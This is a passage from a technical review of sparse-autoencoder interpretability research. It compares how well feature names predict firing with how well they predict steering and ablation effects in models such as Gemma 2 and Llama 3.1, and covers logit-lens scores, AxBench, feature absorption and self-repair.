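where p is the probability of whichever listed token the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. On a neutral prompt the unsteered term is close to zero, so one run per feature is enough. The rank hardly matters in practice. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so for any token among the top thousand the factor in brackets is above 0.99. The output score of 0.81 for "hair" thus means that a single listed token received about four fifths of the probability for the next token.

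A feature can have a high output score without promoting the concept at the top of its list, because any of the 20 tokens counts. One feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has a list that begins with forms of "contact", an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. When Arad and colleagues steered with it, the model repeatedly wrote "lenses". That word is further down the list, so it contributes to the output score. A researcher who named the feature "contact" would be wrong about its effect, which is to produce a word that often follows "contact". Arad and colleagues found the same tendency in other features with an input score of at least 0.1, and they suggest that such features may be less suitable for steering even when their output scores are high.

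Both scores also depend on the logit lens, which leaves out the later layers, so a low output score could mean either that the feature has no clear effect or that the researcher looked for the wrong tokens. Features in the middle layers of both Gemma models tended to score low on both measures, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Arad and colleagues defend the lens by pointing out that many features have coherent token lists, with high input scores, as early as the first two layers. However, a high input score shows that the list matches what activates the feature, not what the feature does.

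The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer readout that takes some of the later computation into account. It averages the derivatives of later activations with respect to those at a given layer over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve it with the J++ lens, which groups the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. Either lens could replace the logit lens in Arad and colleagues' scores. Both still use a single linear map per layer, so a given direction gets the same reading in every context.

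### Names built from effects

The usual explainer has no information about a feature's effects. Researchers have tried three ways of supplying it:

- *Vocabulary projection* gives the explainer the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature and the 50 that it ranks lowest.
- *Token change* holds the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 random passages of 32 tokens each. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most on average and the 20 whose logits fell most.
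- Paulo and colleagues give the explainer ten prompts on which the feature fires, each with the tokens that steering made more likely. In one of their demonstrations for the explainer, the likelier tokens after "Given 4x is less than 10," include "4", "10" and "40", and the name is "numbers". They use separate prompts for scoring.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the first two methods alone and combined with activating passages. In a *raw* combination, the explainer sees the passages and token lists together and writes one name. A *joined* combination lists the separately written names one after another. The researchers also had a language model summarise the separate names, but these summaries did worse than the other combinations in every comparison.

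The names were scored with the three-way choice and with a firing test. In the firing test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses each name to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The name passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. If the feature activates on none of the ten sentences, the name fails, so a poor name for a rarely active feature will usually fail.

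In the main comparison, on Gemma 2 2B and two Llama 3.1 8B models, names from activating passages did better on the firing test and names from effects did better on the three-way choice, often by large margins. Combining the sources improved both results, in Gemma 2 by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single source. The best accuracy on the three-way choice was about 66 percent for residual stream features and 45 to 50 percent for MLP features. After correcting for guessing, the judge recognised about half of the matches for residual stream features and a quarter or fewer for MLP features.

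Effect-based names did less well in further tests on other autoencoders. The table gives the percentage of names that passed each test, with 95 percent intervals that extend at most 3 points either way.

| Source of the name | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: firing | Effect | GPT-2 small, residual stream: firing | Effect | GPT-2 small, MLP: firing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
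| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three, raw | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| All three, joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

For GPT-2's residual stream, the three single sources score nearly the same on the effect test. For Llama, token change scores only 3.5 points higher than activating passages, and their intervals overlap. In GPT-2's MLP layers, names from activating passages score at chance, and nothing else in the table does much better. The clearest gain is on the firing test, where adding token lists to the passages raised the pass rate by 6 to 16 points.

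In the Llama results, the wording of a name also affects its scores. The raw and joined names are based on the same information, but the joined names score 4 points higher on the effect test and 24 points lower on the firing test. Differences between naming methods can therefore be partly due to format, so researchers should keep the format constant when testing whether one source of information is better than another.

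Naming features by their effects takes little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for every MLP feature in Gemma 2 2B, vocabulary projection takes about 140 times less computation than collecting activating passages from even the fairly small text sample that Neuronpedia uses, and token change takes about 390 times less. Effect-based names can also be given to features for which nobody has found activating text, and these make up as much as 29 percent of some Gemma 2 dictionaries. In a sample of these features, prompts based on effect-based names and token lists activated 62 percent of those in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts, though, were just the marker that opens every text followed by one token, so it is unclear whether these features do anything in ordinary use.

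Names built from tokens can describe only what the vocabulary can express, so they may fail for a feature that tracks, for example, position in the text.

### When the two kinds of name differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the firing-based and projection-based names of 100 features from Gemma 2 2B by hand:

| Relation between the names | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different part of one pattern | 23% |
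| The projection-based name is a broader version of the other | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The comparison covered only names that had passed both tests, so agreement may well be lower among features in general. Two different names for the same feature can both be right. For example, one feature fires mainly on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, so it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither "business competition" nor "war" alone would be a good guide to both where the feature fires and what steering with it does.

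The automatic description of the "John" neuron from the first section omits the token the neuron promotes. This is an extreme case because the neuron's two known contexts (a password cracker and a Gospel author) have no obvious subject in common. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what the neuron adds to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Giving an explainer this output would have made its task much easier.

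Choosing better among firing-based descriptions might not have fixed this. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the pipeline that produced the description writes several candidates for each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts its activations. Mentioning "John" therefore gives a candidate no advantage. In their tests on neurons of the same model, descriptions selected this way predicted firing better than any other names, but effect-based names did better on the three-way choice.

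This neuron has its effect when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Reading the vector without checking the activation's sign would give the tokens that the neuron suppresses in these two cases. Autoencoder features with only positive activations don't have this problem.

### One name for many contexts

"John" fits both of the neuron's known effects, but a feature's effect can also change with the prompt. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared two features that an explainer would probably name "green". Both come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but approximates what MLP layers compute. Both features fire on the word "green", and the logit lens gives green-related tokens for both. When the model was asked what colour grass is, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red",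 while suppressing the other had no effect.

The second feature feeds into later features that produce hexadecimal colour codes. On a question about the hex value of green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. From the grass question alone, the feature would have seemed to have no effect on colour answers. Its effect fits the name "green" only when the answer is a code.

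Goel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which of three to five similar-looking features would change the answer to a given prompt. They scored the rank it gave the right feature, where 0 is best and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when shown passages that activate each feature, and adding the tokens each feature promotes under the logit lens barely helped (0.446). Adding a list of the later features each candidate feeds into, instead of the tokens, improved the score to 0.381, and all three together gave 0.355. This preliminary result, from ten groups of features, suggests that two features with the same promoted tokens can have different effects because of what lies between them and the output.

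*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, from July 2026, measures this variation across thousands of features. The method ablates one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records how all the logits change each time, relative to the unedited reconstruction. Each change becomes a vector v of length 1, and the average cosine similarity between contexts is

C = Σ_{i≠k} vᵢ·vₖ / [ n(n − 1) ]

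where n is the number of contexts. C is close to 1 if the ablation always moves the logits in the same direction. When it does not, further tests check whether the changes lie along a few shared directions.

The study covers three autoencoder designs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and two groups of features. One group is active throughout tasks such as copying a random word, applying an invented rule or translating a word. The other was selected because it can change which country the model associates with a city.

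| Features | Number with enough data | One direction | A few directions | No clear structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, rules and translation, all designs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |
| City's country, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| City's country, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| City's country, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

A few features fit other patterns. In the first row, a feature counts once for each task in which it was selected. Even among the features tied to a fact, fewer than one in 400 had an effect in only one direction.

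Names may fit more often than these figures suggest, because C takes every token in the vocabulary into account. Suppose that ablating a feature always lowers "France" by the same amount, that this shared part is half the length of the total change, and that the rest points in an unrelated direction each time. The cosine between two contexts is then only 0.5² = 0.25. The name "France" would correctly describe part of the effect in every context, but most of the change would be something else. A test with a judge could pass this feature, so revealing the rest would require a separate measure of side effects.

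If the copying features are named correctly, the direction of their effect should vary between prompts. A feature that helps the model repeat an earlier word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. The description "repeats the word that came next last time" could cover both effects, but no list of tokens could. The study does not test written names, so whether such descriptions fit these features is an open question.

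The usual tests are poorly suited to names that describe an operation, such as copying. Vocabulary projection gives one list of tokens for all contexts, and token change averages over contexts, so effects specific to some of them, such as those on "apple" or "car", would largely disappear from the result. The three-way choice uses prompts such as "I think", which contain nothing to copy. A researcher would need prompts that allow the operation, and the judge would have to see each prompt beside its edited and unedited continuations. Scoring each type of prompt separately would also show whether a name that passes on average, such as "green", holds for colour words but fails for colour codes.

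## How well naming agreement predicts causal influence

Naming tests take less work than editing a running model, so naming scores would save a lot of effort if they predicted which features change the output. Researchers assume that names predict a feature's effect whenever they search a list of names for a feature to steer with.

Naming agreement can be correlated with causal influence across the features of one autoencoder, or across whole autoencoders, each represented by its average scores. The first correlation helps a researcher pick a feature, and the second helps them pick an autoencoder. The two correlations can have opposite signs. For example, one autoencoder may have higher averages than another on both scores, even though within each of them the features with the most accurate names have the weakest effects.

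The studies also use different causal measures. Some measure only causal influence, while others score whether the steered text fits a concept, which is closer to effect agreement.

### Names of neurons in GPT-2 XL

The earliest of these results comes from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which tested the names that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Jing Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 names with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Even these names were poor predictors of when the neurons fired, with a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. Names assigned at random had an F1 of zero.

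Within this group, simulation scores were almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1). One reason is that the range of scores was narrow. A more basic reason is that each simulation score came from five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its name is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the name can get a perfect score with a precision of only 0.5.

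For the causal test, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that the model solved perfectly and that depend on a named concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activations of a set of neurons with their values from another prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing the tense of a verb and recalling capital cities.

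They chose neurons at random, by the scores of names that mention the concept, or by how selectively each neuron fired on the concept's tokens in the test prompts. Choosing by name did about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. It did better for numbers, but was still far worse than choosing by selectivity. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect.

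The firing record therefore helped to find influential neurons, but the names had lost much of that information. This counts more against those particular names than against using firing as a guide. The successful edits changed hundreds of neurons at once, and no task was found in which editing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

### Across the features of one dictionary

Paulo and colleagues compared fuzzing scores with intervention scores for autoencoder features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and found a slight negative correlation. On average, the effects of features with poor fuzzing scores were somewhat easier to describe.

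The fuzzing scores were for names written from activating passages, while the intervention scores were for the separate, effect-based names described earlier. The correlation therefore relates how easily a feature's firing can be described to how easily its effects can be described, and doesn't show that an accurate name makes steering worse. It also depends on the layer. There was little correlation in early layers, because nearly all intervention scores there were low, or in the last layer, for reasons that are unclear.

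Arad and colleagues found a sharper separation with their input and output scores. They took 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. Most features scored near zero on at least one of the scores, and few scored high on both.

Much of this pattern reflects layer depth. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Pooling all layers therefore produces a negative relation even if the two scores are unrelated within each layer. A researcher who has already chosen a layer needs the relation within that layer, which the pooled result does not give.

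These scores use lists of logit-lens tokens instead of written names. A feature with an accurate name, such as "words that precede a date", could have an input score of zero because its list contains digits. The result is good evidence that the tokens a feature responds to usually differ from the tokens it promotes, but weaker evidence about written names.

### Filtering by output score on AxBench

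If a feature's activations are a poor guide to its steering effect, selecting features by their measured effect on the output should work better. Arad and colleagues first tested this by steering the model on 50 short prompts and counting how many of a feature's listed tokens appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Filtering by output score also helped when they used only features from later layers, so the improvement doesn't come only from selecting late-layer features.

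That test is partly circular, since the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025, gives a more independent check. It pairs written concepts with features, and a language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it follows the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

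score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that fails completely on any of the three gets zero, so a model that only repeats the concept word cannot score well. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from examples of each concept, and LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
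| Autoencoder features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with the original AxBench scores. Their unfiltered rerun already scored higher than the original, which they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with the rerun, filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31.

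The filtered averages cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the averages for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. If the filter removes a concept's feature, someone who needs to steer towards that concept learns only not to use that feature. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the best filtered features.

### Across ninety autoencoders

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared naming scores with steering scores across whole autoencoders. They trained 90 autoencoders on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, using five designs at six levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder's naming score was its average detection accuracy over 1,000 features. Its steering score was its average AxBench score over 100 of those features. They chose the steering strength on five instructions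 and tested it on five others.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation between naming score and steering was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that when two of these autoencoders differ in naming score, the one with the higher score also steers better about 65 percent of the time. Noise in either average would weaken the correlation, so the underlying relation may be somewhat stronger.

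Sparsity could explain part of it, since it affects both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only autoencoders with similar sparsity, the average τ fell to 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. The relation was clear only for the sparsest ones:

| Active features per token | τ |
|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 |
| About 80 | 0.35 |
| About 160 | 0.18 |
| About 320 | 0.18 |
| About 520 | −0.22 |
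| About 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 autoencoders, and only the first row's correlation is significant at the 5 percent level. The correlation may also depend on the autoencoder's design. It was positive for four of the five designs and −0.20 for the fifth, Gated, but with 18 autoencoders per design, that exception could be chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected individual features by *Δ token confidence*. Token confidence is computed from the k most likely next tokens:

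C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

A low C means the model strongly favours a few tokens. The researchers amplified each feature, measured how much C changed in either direction, and preferred features with large changes. The size of the change measures causal influence without using the feature's name or its logit-lens tokens.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
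| By output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| By Δ token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These averages imply improvements of 13 to 41 percent over the output score, less than the 52.52 percent in the abstract. The choice of features also depended partly on steering results, because the procedure steered with several groups of features from each autoencoder and kept the best one. Even so, features with a large effect of any kind steered towards their concepts better than average.

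The τ of −0.07 between naming scores and each autoencoder's *percentage gain* from selecting features is evidence that naming scores do not predict how much an autoencoder benefits from selection. The abstract describes this result as the correlation between naming and steering vanishing after selection, but the τ was not calculated from steering scores after selection. If selection doubled every autoencoder's steering score, the gains would all be equal and could not correlate with naming scores, yet the original τ of 0.298 between naming and steering would be unchanged. Whether naming scores still predict which autoencoder steers best after selection is an open question.

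### Why observed activations need not determine an edit's effect

Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason for caution. Suppose that a researcher has recorded the activations h on a set of prompts and the output F(h) for each. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to every difference between the recorded activations, and define a second function

F′(h) = F(h) + ζᵀ(h − h₁)

where h₁ is one of the recorded activations. On every recorded prompt the added term is zero, so F and F′ give identical outputs. For an edit that adds δ, however, the two effects differ by ζᵀδ. Unless δ is itself a combination of the recorded differences, some choice of ζ gives this term any size and either sign. No statistic computed from the records can therefore determine the edit's effect, and this includes correlations, group averages and the weights of a classifier. A name written from activating passages is based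 on the same kind of record, so it has the same limitation.

Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts per group. The recorded differences within a group therefore covered at most ten directions, and the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside them. The argument weakens as the sample becomes more varied, because a large enough sample may cover every direction. It also allows for any smooth function, whereas a real model is one fixed function that may behave predictably in new directions. The argument shows that records can't guarantee correct predictions of effects, but how well they predict effects in practice has to be tested by experiment.

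For the experiment, they turned an association into a prediction. A linear regression, or *probe*, predicted the answer's log-probability from how far the activation at the final token points along a feature's decoder direction. The slope times the size of an edit is the change that the association implies. This differs from the true first-order effect, the intervention attribution described earlier, by exactly three terms:

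- *Curvature.* The probe fits one slope across many prompts, while the effect of a small edit depends on the slope at each prompt. The two can differ when the output does not change in a straight line.
- *Omitted variables.* In ordinary text, other parts of the activation change along with the feature, and the probe credits the feature with their effects. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, yet editing the first alone changes nothing. This term also covers edits at earlier tokens, which a probe on the final token misses.
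- *Varying edits.* This is the error, noted earlier for ablation, that comes from multiplying an average edit by an average sensitivity. The term is zero for steering with a fixed vector.

Across GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the median attribution for a steering edit was only 3 to 5 percent of the size the probe implied. The curvature and omitted-variable terms were each about as large as the probe's slope, or somewhat smaller.

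The "Turkish" example from the section on editing shows this kind of mismatch. Guo and colleagues had ranked features by a statistical measure of how important their activations are for predicting the answer. The feature whose ablation barely changed the probability of "Turkish" ranked first of the 39 selected for that task, and the feature whose ablation raised that probability ranked 23rd. They picked this example after the main analysis, by a rule that required a contrast, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

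The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size, but for ablations of single features, the probe gave the right sign in only 17 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 91 to 97 percent already reported for attribution. The probe scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing partly because it predicts zero for any feature that never fires at the final token, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Random guessing between positive and negative avoids that penalty, but the probe was still of little use for predicting an ablation's effect.

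The choice of method also affected which features ranked highest. In 28 comparisons, attribution identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the importance measure 3 times and the size of the probe's slope once. Sets of features chosen by attribution also had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by the probe. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance measure in three of the four models, but not in Gemma 2 2B.

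These tests used statistics that link activations to an answer, not written names. Such associations can also predict causal effects better than they did here. In the sentiment experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed, the weights of a linear classifier had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the direction and size of steering effects across 116 features, but only 0.10 with size alone. That classifier uses many features at once and is applied to the same token that the edit changes. Both should reduce the omitted-variable term, which may be why the classifier predicted direction better than the probe did.

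### Features that predict wrong answers

A feature that is active when a model makes mistakes is an obvious candidate for an edit to correct them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested this idea on multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, using the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Their readout was the margin

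m = logit of the correct answer − logit of the strongest wrong answer

Classifiers using autoencoder activations at the final prompt token separated wrong from correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. Some of this signal could come from the format of the question, so the researchers ranked the features by how much they depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the topic or length of the text. They rejected any feature above the 80th percentile on at least one of these four controls. Further filters left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates, from which they chose 55 with strong evidence of predicting errors and a decoder direction relevant to the choice of answer.

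They edited each feature on up to ten test prompts where it was most active, in five ways: setting it to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They compared these features with randomly chosen active ones. The table also includes features from HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers, which they adapted as a baseline.

| Tokens edited | Features | Edits | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Average absolute change in margin |
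|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Answer options | Selected | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Answer options | Random | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Final prompt token | Selected | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Final prompt token | Random | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
| Final prompt token | HalluSAE | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

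On the question and option tokens together, the selected features changed the margin more than random ones (0.187 against 0.146) and corrected a larger share of wrong answers (0.189 percent against 0.058 percent). Both differences are statistically clear, so the selected features had more influence than average on these tokens. At the final prompt token, however, they had less influence than random ones.

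The influence was of little practical use, since edits to the question and options corrected 35 answers and made 36 others wrong. The average signed change in the margin was close to zero because some edits helped the correct answer and others hurt it. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed only the prompt template or the order of the options, selected features were no more consistent than random ones in the direction of their effect. After they adjusted for the size of the edit and its context, the advantage in margin change remained for the option tokens but not for the question tokens.

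HalluSAE shows that features' ability to predict errors, influence outputs and correct answers can differ widely. Its features shifted the margin about eleven times as much as the selected features at the same token, but they did not correct detectably more answers. They predicted errors only slightly better than random sets of features, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.761. The HalluSAE and selected features differ in more than how they were chosen, because HalluSAE's were active on 58 percent of prompts at the median, compared with about 0.1 percent for the selected features.

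Of HalluSAE's 711 features, 95.5 percent failed the artifact screen in every setting where the method had selected them. The screen is strict. If its four controls were independent, an ordinary feature would have a 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, chance of passing all of them, so 59 percent of ordinary features would fail. The much higher failure rate for HalluSAE suggests that much of what its features track is the form of the question rather than the error, though failing the screen does not prove this for any single feature.

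### The case for firing-based evidence

Even so, the filtered features on AxBench did steer, and in some systems a feature's firing and its causal effect agree well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited a driving model's camera images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian. Among the features that responded most to each edit, those whose activation rose more also tended to increase braking more when the researchers amplified them directly.

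This setting is favourable in two ways. Editing one thing in an image leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, which avoids many of the coincidences that affect ordinary correlations. The output is also a single quantity with an obvious relation to the concept, since a car should brake for a red light. A feature name such as "legal terms" doesn't make it as clear what a language model should write.

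In language models, careful selection can find features that do well on both naming and causal tests. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,072 features. The agents could write test passages and see which features fired, but they could not steer. The benchmark then scored each chosen feature on how well it separated the concept from hard negatives and unrelated text, and on how much steering with it increased the concept compared with the stronger of two controls (no edit and a random direction of equal length). Both scores are out of 100.

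Reference features chosen by experts scored 98.9 for separation and 57.8 for steering. The best scores by any agent were 92.9 and 31.5, close to the experts on separation but little more than half as high on steering. Part of the steering gap may come from how the benchmark chose the reference features, some of which were public presets for steering. Steering strength was also set differently for the two groups.

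However, agents that found more selective features also tended to find features that steered better. Across the ten agents, the published averages for separation and steering have a rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation across agents does not mean that the more selective of two features will steer better, because a more capable agent may do better on both measures for separate reasons.

For some purposes, a feature's effect on the output does not matter. A monitor that raises an alarm when a feature fires never edits the model, so it needs a name that predicts firing with good precision at realistic rates. The same is true of using features to discover topics in a large collection of text. The multiple-choice features could in principle help flag unreliable answers, even though editing them rarely corrected any. The artifact screen is still relevant because a monitor that responds to the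 format of a question may fail when the format changes.

It is also reasonable to start a search for features to edit by looking at when they fire. Guo and colleagues recommend using discovery statistics to find candidates, and basing any claim about an intervention's result on evidence about that specific intervention. Attribution can then narrow the list before any real edits. Decoder geometry may also help, although its value varies between models. On Qwen3-8B, Khan and colleagues found that it predicted whether a feature could be steered, but not which of the steerable features needed the least steering strength.

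## Why a feature can pass one test and fail the other

A feature can have an accurate name and no measurable effect, or a strong effect that its name does not describe. Each result has several possible causes, which call for different responses. If later layers do not use the feature, there is no point in steering with it. If the researcher edited the wrong token, the feature may still be usable. The original scores rarely distinguish these cases, but a short follow-up experiment often can.

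### No effect because the edit missed

Ablating a feature whose activation is already zero changes nothing, even if later layers would use the feature when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) therefore reports the *fired fraction*, the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires, beside every ablation result. Measuring it takes one pass through the encoder and no edits, so it makes sense to check it first.

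The feature may also fire at a token that no longer affects the output. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and ablated features at the word being spelled. After layer 17 these ablations had little effect, because attention had already moved the letter information to the final token. A late-layer feature at "dog" could therefore have an accurate name and no influence, even though the model used the same information earlier. Repeating the ablation at other tokens and in earlier layers would reveal this.

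*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the effects of suppressing eight features of an image classifier. Suppressing a feature only at the location where it fired most had almost no effect. Suppressing it across the whole image had a larger effect but changed no predictions.

The value that replaces the activation matters too. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put different edits on one scale, using pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If an edit sets an activation to v, its dose is

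λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is the activation on the prompt being edited, a′ is the activation on its partner, and m is halfway between them. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the activation its partner's value.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and doses are scaled so that 1 is a statement's own activation and −1 is its partner's. Zero ablation is a dose of −2 on true statements, which overshoots the value for false ones. On false statements it is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal that the statement is false. If the output responds in proportion to the dose, the two effects have opposite signs and partly cancel when averaged. A feature that is at zero on all false statements avoids this problem, because ablating it on a true statement sets it to the partner's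 value. For features that are active almost everywhere, testing several doses between −1 and 1 is more informative than a single ablation.

### Feature absorption

Sometimes a feature does not activate on a text that clearly contains the concept the feature is named after. Chanin and colleagues called one cause of this *feature absorption* and traced it to the training objective.

The main example comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", which the model can spell. A second feature, which fires on variants of "short", is active there instead. A linear probe finds a "starts with S" direction, and the second feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with it, about a fifth of the first feature's. But the second feature's activation is about five times as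 large, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

Ablation confirmed that the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature's direction matters. On the word "short", ablating this feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

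This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The word "short" then produces s + w. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, reconstruct this at a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along s + w reconstructs it equally well with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of √2 (about 1.41). Training therefore favours putting both directions into the "short" feature and keeping the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word.

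Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they appeared independently. But when one concept appeared only together with a second, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

To measure how often this happens in language models, they took words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly and calculated

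absorption rate = absorbed cases / words the probe gets right

"A is for Absorption" counts a word as absorbed if every main feature for its first letter is inactive and one other feature, aligned with the probe's direction, has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. It reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes cases where the main feature is weakly active or several features take its place. The experiments cover only spelling, for which correct labels are easy to obtain, so the rate for concepts such as deception could be very different.

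Ordinary naming tests can easily miss absorption, because random passages where the feature is inactive seldom contain the few words it wrongly skips. Finding those words requires a label that does not depend on the feature, such as a spelling rule or a trained probe. The researcher can then ablate whatever fires on them. A monitor that relies on the named feature will miss these cases, and ablating that feature on them will have no effect.

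### Redundancy and compensation

A feature can also fire at the right token and contribute to the answer, yet have little effect when ablated because other parts of the model make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a component x that normally equals an input u and a later component f that depends on both:

y = x + f(x, u)

Two versions of f keep the output y the same when x is set to zero:

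- In *erasure*, f = −x. The later component always cancels x, so y is always zero.
- In *self-repair*, f = 0 while x is intact and f = u once x changes. The later component is a backup, and y stays at u.

Ablating x alone has no effect under either self-repair or erasure. Disabling both components distinguishes the two, because y then falls from u to zero under self-repair but stays at zero under erasure.

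Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in real models of several families and sizes. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of the recovery came from the model's final rescaling step, and part from small groups of neurons that had been counteracting the ablated head.

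Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons do not switch on in response to damage. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models, in each of which one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed the core neurons' activation by different doses and measured the contribution E of 81 later directions, which included individual neurons. For 68 of these, the contribution followed a line with a reliable slope:

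E(λ) = own + γλ

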